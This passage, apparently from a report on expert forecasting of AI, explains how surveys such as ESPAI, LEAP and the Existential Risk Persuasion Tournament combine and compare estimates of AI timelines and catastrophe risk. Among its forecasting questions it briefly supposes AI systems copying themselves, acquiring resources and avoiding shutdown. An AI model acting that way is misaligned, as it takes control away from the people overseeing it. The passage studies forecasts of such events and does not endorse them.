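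Each ESPAI respondent gave three pairs of year and probability, in either the fixed-year or the fixed-probability form. Raw answers in different forms can't be averaged together, so the researchers fit a curve to each person's three pairs and read off that person's probability for a given year, such as 2047. The curves also make survey rounds comparable, since "within 20 years" meant 2042 in one round and 2043 in the next.

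ESPAI uses the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, control how it climbs. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years closely matches these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two answers exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance that the machines would take longer from 10% to 0.02%.

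This happened because the researchers chose the curve with the smallest total squared error. Turning a 90% answer into 100% adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to that total, while missing the 50% answer by 20 percentage points adds 0.04. The best-scoring curve can therefore match two answers and miss the third. Adamczewski recommends the log loss, a penalty that rises steeply when a curve assigns almost no probability to something the respondent thought possible.

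A gamma curve must eventually approach 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks full automation may never happen. ESPAI's group forecast for full automation reaches 80% in 2843. For everyone who answered the fixed-year questions, the curve after 2073 is extrapolation, because those questions stopped at 50 years.

### Why the tails depend on the curve

LEAP's panelists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution when the quantity has a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage of work hours does, and a gamma distribution when it has only one limit. They choose the curve whose percentiles come closest to the three answers.

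Half of the probability lies outside the range those answers cover. In 2025 the median expert's percentiles for global private investment in AI in 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. Gamma and lognormal curves, both common choices for quantities that can't be negative, can each come within $10 billion of all three. But the chance that investment will exceed $1 trillion is about 0.3% under the gamma curve and about 1.5% under the lognormal. We can't tell from the expert's answers which is right. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. It would be better to ask about extreme outcomes directly.

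### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 12.2%, and 10 percentage points of that come from the 50% answer.

The geometric mean of odds is a third option. It converts each probability to odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Here it gives 1.0%, almost the same as the median, but a change in one answer affects the two differently.

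| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Lowest is 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Highest is 90% instead of 50% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Lowest is exactly 0% | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |

The mean suits a decision-maker who has no idea which expert to believe. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the chance of extinction is 12.2%. However, the mean barely changes when an expert answers one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, and a few careless high answers can raise it a lot. The median is the middle expert's answer, so it isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, whether those answers are careless or well-founded.

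The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to very small and very large probabilities. That is an advantage if an expert who says 0.0001% has good reasons for going so low, and a weakness if she only means "very unlikely". A single answer of 0% also makes the group estimate zero. Many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski had to replace extreme answers with milder ones before using this method, and the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, it came out close to the ordinary mean, so in this comparison taking the mean had about the same effect as treating anyone more than 90% sure as only 90% sure.

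The choice between median and mean also matters for real extinction forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Someone could report either as "what AI researchers think". The median better describes a typical researcher, but the higher mean shows that a sizeable minority gave much higher numbers, which a policymaker would also want to know.

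When people divide 100% among mutually exclusive options, researchers usually report means, because medians may not add up to 100%. If three panelists each put 80% on a different one of three impact levels and 10% on each of the others, the median for every level is 10%, for a total of 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and total 100%. Murphy and colleagues use means for this reason on the Technological Richter Scale and the scenarios for AI progress, but medians on most other questions, so LEAP's figures for different questions may be different kinds of average.

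### How much the choices moved ESPAI's dates

For forecasts of dates, researchers can also choose whether to fix a year and combine everyone's probabilities for it, or fix a probability and combine everyone's years. Averaging years fails badly because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents were asked in how many years full automation would have a 10% chance, their median answer was 40 years and their mean was about 508,000.

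The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities for a given year or over years for a given probability. If half of the respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 50% or more, the same half expect the chance to reach 50% in 2050 or earlier. Adamczewski adopted the median for this convenience, and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

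His reanalysis of the 2023 round changed the published method in several ways.

| Choice | Published method | Alternative | Effect on the group forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of misfit | Squared error | Log loss | Hardly any |
| Type of curve | Gamma | A flexible curve through all three answers | Hardly any |
| Combining people | Mean of probabilities | Median | 50% years barely move; range of likely dates narrows |
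| Combining questions | HLMI and full automation kept apart | One forecast | 50% years of 2047 and 2110 become 2073 |

(His recalculation puts the published full-automation date at 2110 instead of 2116.)

The type of curve makes little difference, which is reassuring because some of the gamma curves fitted badly. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the poor fits have so little effect on the total, but suggests that the many acceptable ones outweigh them.

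Merging the two questions accounts for nearly all of the change in the headline year. It gives a date 26 years later than the HLMI figure alone and 37 years earlier than the other question's figure. Both shifts come from deciding that the two questions are about the same event, which is not a statistical choice in the narrow sense.

Switching from the mean to the median changes the estimates for the other dates. By 2110, the published curves have reached 80% for HLMI and 50% for full automation, so a simple average of them would give 65%, whereas Adamczewski's median curve reaches 80% in 2103. Around 2050, the median is lower, at about 20% compared with about 35% for the average. The median therefore gives more extreme probabilities at both early and late dates, from the same answers.

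This extra confidence is somewhat suspect where opinion is split. Adamczewski found that respondents' estimates of the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. In a group of 100 where 51 people say 2% and 49 say 98%, the median is 2%. If two people change sides, the median jumps to 98%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%. A chart of all the answers is then more informative than the median or the mean.

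### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

A wide group forecast can mean that each expert is unsure or that the experts are sure of different things. To tell these apart, LEAP's researchers first build a pooled distribution by averaging the experts' fitted curves, using the weights that correct for who replied. Drawing an outcome from this distribution is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's forecast.

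They then split its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, using the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | i)] + Var(E[Y | i])

Here Y is the outcome and i is the randomly chosen expert. The first term, the average of the experts' own variances, measures how uncertain the experts are on average. The second term, the variance of their means, measures how much they disagree with each other.

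Two invented pairs of experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecasts | 10% and 30% | 15% and 25% |
| Each expert's standard deviation | 5 points | 10 points |
| Variance within forecasters | 25 | 100 |
| Variance between forecasters | 100 | 25 |
| Total variance | 125 | 125 |
| Share due to disagreement | 80% | 20% |

Both pooled distributions have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of about 11 points, so someone who saw only those figures couldn't tell the pairs apart. But the first pair are fairly confident and contradict each other, so at least one is probably wrong, whereas the second pair mostly agree that the answer is hard to know.

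Murphy and colleagues found that, across all the LEAP questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was within individual forecasters' answers and 51% was between forecasters. Someone who consults a single LEAP expert will therefore miss about half of the variation in the panel's views, even if that expert is honest about her uncertainty. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, compared with 9% to 28% for a typical expert's own distribution.

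The split between uncertainty and disagreement doesn't change consistently as forecasts reach further ahead. For work hours, the share due to uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030, while the standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 points. Both kinds of variation therefore grew, but disagreement grew faster. For AI-discovered drugs, the share due to uncertainty rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

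These percentages are less reliable than they look. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, which on these questions come from the fitted curves. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, as people often do, the calculation understates the uncertainty they ought to have. Some apparent disagreement may also come from the wording of the questions, so Adamczewski notes that a purist might call the opinions in ESPAI unstable instead of saying that the experts disagree.

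The shaded band on ESPAI's published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average curve, and it is narrow because thousands of people replied. Individual opinions vary much more widely. In Adamczewski's merged forecast, the middle half of respondents gave anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048. Grace and colleagues point out that the band narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample was larger, not because views converged.

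### Why a pooled forecast can be badly calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) show that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a similar result that Hora proved in 2004 for two forecasts that cover a whole range of outcomes.

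The reason is that forecasters often know different things. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two analysts, one in Russia and one in the United States, who each follow their local news. Suppose each has an independent source that is right 80% of the time about events that happen half the time. Each analyst says 80% when her source says yes and 20% when it says no, and each is perfectly calibrated. Over 100 events, the results would be roughly as follows:

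| The analysts' forecasts | Cases | Average forecast | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34 | 80% | 32 (94%) |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32 | 50% | 16 (50%) |
| Both 20% | 34 | 20% | 2 (6%) |

When two independent sources agree, their combined evidence is stronger than either source alone. Averaging doesn't account for this, so it gives estimates that are too low when the probability is high and too high when it is low. The median and the geometric mean of odds would also give 80% in the first row, so neither fixes this.

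The same thing happens to forecasts of quantities. According to *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014), averaged distributions tend towards underconfidence as the forecasters' means spread further apart. The paper proposes dropping the forecasts with the lowest and highest means before averaging. Ranjan and Gneiting keep all the forecasts but correct the average with a curve that might, for instance, turn 80% into 94%.

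It is unclear whether forecasts about AI need such a correction, or in which direction. Experts who have read the same papers and tried the same models don't have independent evidence, so when two say 80%, the best combined estimate may be close to 80%. If they are also overconfident, averaging their different views produces a wider and possibly more realistic range. Murphy and colleagues cite Ranjan and Gneiting's result and acknowledge that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. They use pooling to describe the full spread of expert belief, which it does well whether or not those beliefs are calibrated.

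Forecasters of elections or the weather can estimate the correction from a long record of forecasts and outcomes. No such record exists for AI's effects decades ahead. A correction learned from LEAP's short-term questions might not suit its questions about 2040, because experts could be too cautious about next year and too confident about the distant future.

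## What happens to estimates when forecasters argue

A formula for combining forecasts ignores the reasons behind them, so researchers can first show forecasters one another's reasoning and let them revise their answers. This should help when people disagree because some misread the question or missed an important fact. But it has brought forecasters only slightly closer together on the long-run risks of AI, even when they could win prizes for persuading each other.

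### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, often more than once. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

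Suppose five experts estimate the chance of some AI disaster in two rounds:

| Expert | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
| D | 30% | 15% |
| E | 60% | 20% |

The second answers are much closer together, although the median is 10% both times. Perhaps E first took "disaster" to include minor accidents, and corrected that mistake when she revised her answer. But she might also know about a dangerous system that her employer hasn't announced, and have lowered her estimate only because everyone else's was so much lower, in which case the group has lost its best information. The numbers are the same either way, so the organisers have to read the explanations to find out which happened.

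Convergence among experts is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Disagreement that lasts through several rounds is more informative than disagreement in the first round, because by then the experts have had a chance to clear up misunderstandings.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm within five years, using three Delphi rounds in late 2025. Assuming organisations and governments continue their current practices, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even assuming people take practical steps to reduce them.

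These figures are high partly because the threshold for a catastrophe was low. More than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count, whereas the XPT and LEAP required the deaths of over a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the harm scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

Their summary gives only the final ratings, so it doesn't show how far the experts moved between rounds or whether they had agreed from the start. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% applies only to the panel's average of 21.5%, so it doesn't show this either.

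The harm scale had no category for one of the risks, harm to AI systems themselves, so the organisers told experts to adapt the category for human rights. In their written explanations, several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about this instruction rather than a judgement about the risk's importance. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main chart.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

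The XPT tested whether direct argument would change estimates more. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other sources. Some accounts reverse these numbers, including the one Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, but that account's results table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

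The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, they worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could win prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward accuracy.

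Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Counting all causes, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar gives the medians for AI alone, where "experts" means about 30 specialists in AI:

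| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters disagree most, in relative terms, about extinction risk in the near future. The experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100.

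Different views about when AGI will arrive could explain part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, from any cause, was then 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI in the tournament. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. That took it from about nine times the superforecasters' median to six times, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens after AGI arrives.

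The groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so they may have favoured AI because they thought work on it was underfunded.

Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Critics of the tournament blamed a lack of real engagement. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. One participant recalled that team discussions tailed off. Another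 hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain to intelligent sceptics why he took AI so seriously.

Different starting assumptions, or priors, could also have kept the groups apart. Suppose extinction requires six things to go wrong, such as developers building a very capable AI, failing to control it and failing to stop it in time. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 0.76⁶, or about 19%. Someone who gives each step 33% gets about 0.13%. If the second person is persuaded to raise one step to 76%, her total is still only about 0.3%. Good arguments about particular steps could therefore change some of her opinions but barely change her overall forecast.

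### Bringing eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts together

The institute held a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023 to test the criticism about engagement. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify where they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

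The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT. They had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and recruited them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

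Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read introductory material on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's position.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

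| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but most of that drop can't be attributed to the debate. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began. Only one cited a better understanding of a point relevant to the debate, how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The project also had no comparison group of people who forecast twice without debating in between, so even the small movement might have happened anyway.

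The gap didn't depend on whether an outcome with a few survivors counts as extinction. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

The two sides seemed to understand each other. At the end of the project, concerned participants correctly listed the sceptics' main points, for example that killing everyone is hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The sceptics did nearly as well with the concerned group's arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out one, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making that argument, so omitting it was hardly a serious failure of understanding.

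### Searching for an event that would change minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Forecasters spent around ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four that were developed further.

A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important. Almost everyone would worry more if AI killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents before 2030, but a sceptic who gives that a 0.2% chance expects to learn very little from watching for it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of each event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. They used those answers to calculate the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

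In their example, an invented forecaster called Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her catastrophe forecast to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, her forecast if it doesn't happen must be (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

To measure how much Alice would learn, we need a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for a probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is zero when she is certain either way and greatest when she thinks the chances are even. With logarithms to base 10, her figures are:

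| | Chance of this happening | Forecast of catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she learns anything | – | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI copies itself and avoids shutdown | 35% | 28% | 0.2575 |
| It doesn't | 65% | 15.7% | 0.1887 |

Learning whether the event happens would lower her expected entropy from 0.2173 to 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887, or 0.2128, a reduction of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.2173. The event would therefore resolve about 2% of her uncertainty, comparable to some of the best questions the concerned group found.

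To build a conditional tree, the researchers repeat this search. They put the most informative event at the first fork, then look for the next most informative event separately on each branch. For instance, the next fork might be about whether governments respond by restricting AI if it has copied itself by 2030, but about progress in robotics if it hasn't. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts.

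A link in a tree doesn't have to be causal. A participant might worry more if the US passed strict AI laws, even if she thought the laws would reduce the danger, because their passage would suggest that something alarming had happened.

### Why the best question would close so little of the gap

The strongest crux that could bring the groups together was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants, given the aliases Blake and Yael.

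| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a combined probability of about 22%. Weighting the gap with the finding by 22% and the gap without it by 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, or 5%, using a measure based on logarithms.

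In this example, the gap would narrow only if the evaluators didn't find the abilities, because Yael would then worry less. If they did find them, both would worry more, but Yael's worry would increase far more than Blake's.

No single event could easily have done much better. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise her forecast to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Several surprises together might move her further, but the organisers didn't ask for forecasts that assumed more than one event.

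The answers also showed whose opinions each side trusted. The concerned group's most informative question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their own estimates of the risk. If they said so, the group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would stay the same. The sceptics learned most from whether superforecasters would become more worried. Hardly any questions ranked highly for both groups, so evidence that would settle one group's main doubts would often not change the other's estimates.

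Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if US growth averaged at least 4% a year to 2030, a rate that several participants considered unremarkable. Explosive growth was more informative for the concerned group, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, 10 of the 22 participants would worry more and eight would worry less. Some of the eight reasoned that such growth would show that humans had managed to control powerful AI.

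### Closer agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period in which such an outcome occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
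| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are separate medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the headline result, the chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years. The concerned group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The concerned group expected the danger to arrive this century, while the sceptics spread it over many centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it shows that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

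The agreement comes from changing two things at once, the period and the definition of a bad outcome. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. Including milder outcomes cuts that ratio to less than five, and then extending the period to a thousand years cuts it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, including the milder outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the period then narrows it to 10. The groups also still differed somewhat in outlook, as the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of avoiding all these outcomes was higher than the estimates of at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

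Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that the remaining few percent of tasks might be important and hard to automate, that AI would need physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that people might choose not to deploy it widely. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up its own improvement, so the final steps would come quickly.

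### Failed persuasion, reasonable disagreement or too little time

The nine superforecasters among the sceptics had already been through the XPT before spending another eight weeks on the subject, so unfamiliarity with the arguments is unlikely to explain their low forecasts. However, the organisers chose people who still put the extinction risk below 1% after the tournament, which excluded any superforecasters who had been persuaded during it to go higher. More time together might work better in person or in smaller groups, as the institute suggests, but the results don't show that views were steadily converging when the project ended.

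The concerned group's arguments may not have been good enough. One commenter on the institute's summary argued that if a long, complicated argument can't bring intelligent people with good forecasting records anywhere near its conclusion, that is strong evidence against it. He added that AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because their work matters enormously if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a 2% or 3% risk.

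This objection has some force, but it assumes that superforecasters are good judges of this kind of argument. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Another commenter pointed out that this trust in theory may not be a general habit of mind, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory.

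Neither starting point is obviously unreasonable, and the split isn't unique to these two groups. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI risk. Reasonable disagreement therefore seems the best description of what happened, though social loyalty may have contributed. A forecaster who would change her mind only if her own side did might be conforming, or might sensibly assume that people she trusts had learned something new.

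Even if the disagreement is reasonable, one of the two forecasts, 20% or 0.12%, may be better than the other. The answers to most of the 2030 questions will show which group understood the near future better. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, while the median sceptic gave 1%. But even if one group does clearly better on these questions, that won't settle how far to trust its forecasts for 2100.

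## How estimates moved between surveys of AI researchers

In the 2022 round of ESPAI, AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the October 2023 round, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The forecast had barely changed between earlier rounds. Each round surveys different people, so part of any change may come from who answered.

### Müller and Bostrom's starting point

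Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 26 belonged to the Greek AI association. The median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The most-cited authors gave a later median date for a 50% chance, 2050.

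Three years later, the first ESPAI round produced a 50% date of 2061. This was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's date, during a period when neural networks learned to recognise images and a computer beat one of the world's best Go players. The surveys differ too much for the gap to show that researchers had become more cautious. ESPAI defines HLMI much more strictly. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of the raw answers, while ESPAI's organisers average fitted curves. Two-thirds of the earlier sample came from conferences on the prospect or theory of thinking machines.

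Müller and Bostrom also asked everyone to supply years, which tends to produce earlier dates. The ESPAI respondents who supplied years in 2023 gave the same 50% date, 2040, for a harder achievement. This weakly suggests that opinion has moved towards earlier dates since 2012, but the samples are too different to establish it.

### Six years with little movement

The ESPAI rounds are much easier to compare with one another, because the organisers kept the questions nearly identical. Grace and colleagues give these dates for the first three:

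| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. That change means little, because the organisers first reported the 2022 date as 2059 and revised it to 2060 after minor changes to their code and data cleaning.

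Between 2016 and 2022, researchers became slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress than the one-year change in the 50% date suggests. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, which implies perhaps a 7% chance by 2022. HLMI had not arrived by then, so researchers who had learned nothing else should have spread that 7% over the remaining years, which pushes every date back. If the 2016 curve rises steadily between its two published points and continues at the same rate for a few years, this adjustment moves the 10% date to about 2030 and the 50% date to about 2064. The 2022 respondents gave earlier dates, 2029 and 2060, so the move of the 10% date from 2025 to 2029 does not indicate growing doubt.

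In the six years between those two rounds, language models began to write fluent paragraphs and AI systems began to predict protein structures. Researchers may have expected roughly this much progress, or most of them may have had no reason to reconsider a date they had never thought much about.

The estimate for full automation of labour moved the other way, from 2138 to 2164. If the 2022 curve also rises steadily between its published points, the estimated probability of full automation by 2138 fell from 50% in 2016 to about 41% in 2022. Chance could produce a difference of this size, because only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their opinions were widely scattered.

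### Going back to the 2016 respondents

Only one study in this series, *Forecasting AI Progress* by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, returned to earlier respondents. It was published in 2022, but the survey took place in late 2019 and included both researchers from the 2016 round and new ones. In aggregate, respondents gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and the new researchers' views were similar to those of the 2016 respondents. The 2019 estimate was about the same as those from 2016 and 2022.

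Surveying the same people again should make it possible to tell whether estimates moved because respondents changed their minds or because the sample changed. But Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition. Theirs required machines to accomplish "every or almost every" task that humans can currently do, while ESPAI's required them to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than humans.

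Comparing answers from the same respondents removes the problem of a changing sample, but it can't correct for a changed question. Suppose a researcher thought in 2016 that machines would manage almost every task by 2050 and the last few by 2060. Asked about every task, she answered 2060. In 2019 she is asked about almost every task instead. If she hasn't changed her mind, she should answer 2050, which looks as if her forecast has moved ten years earlier. If she answers 2060 again, her forecast looks unchanged, but it has moved ten years later.

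### Thirteen years and forty-eight years

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about fourteen months apart, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. AI Impacts summarised this as a drop of one to five decades, which makes it sound as if researchers revised their forecast for full automation nearly four times as much as their forecast for HLMI.

In probability terms, the forecasts for HLMI and full automation both rose by about 17 percentage points, if we again assume that the 2022 curves rise steadily between their 10% and 50% points. The 2022 curve for HLMI passes 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060, so it gives about a 33% chance by 2047, the year by which the 2023 curve gives 50%. The 2022 curve for full automation passes 10% in 2050 and 50% in 2164, so it gives about a 33% chance by 2116, where the 2023 curve again gives 50%.

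The full-automation date moved further because its curve is so flat. In 2022 each extra percentage point of probability took a little under three years to accumulate for full automation, but only about nine months for HLMI. A small change of opinion moves a flat curve's midpoint by decades. (The real curves probably bend, so 17 points is a rough figure, but the comparison between them should hold reasonably well.)

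The earliest dates moved less. The 10% date for HLMI went from 2029 to 2027, and for both questions the 10% date in 2023 was still slightly later than in 2016. The 2023 results therefore added little for readers mainly concerned with whether advanced AI could arrive very soon.

### A change of opinion or a change of sample

The obvious explanation for the shift is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity. A change in the sample may also have contributed, because the organisers expanded it from two publication venues to six in 2023.

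The new venues are unlikely to have caused the shift. If they had, answers from the original two venues should have stayed near 2060, but Grace and colleagues found that those answers were close to everyone else's.

Respondents educated in Asia, whose HLMI forecasts were 11 years earlier than the rest, may have been more common at the new venues. But even a 20-percentage-point rise in their share of the sample would have made the overall forecast only about two years earlier. A sample made up entirely of people educated in Asia would still not account for the 13-year shift.

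The check on venues doesn't account for turnover among respondents, since a fast-growing conference takes in many newcomers each year. In the 2023 data, however, neither respondents' time in the field nor their citation counts had a significant effect on their HLMI forecasts. Turnover therefore probably caused at most a small part of the change.

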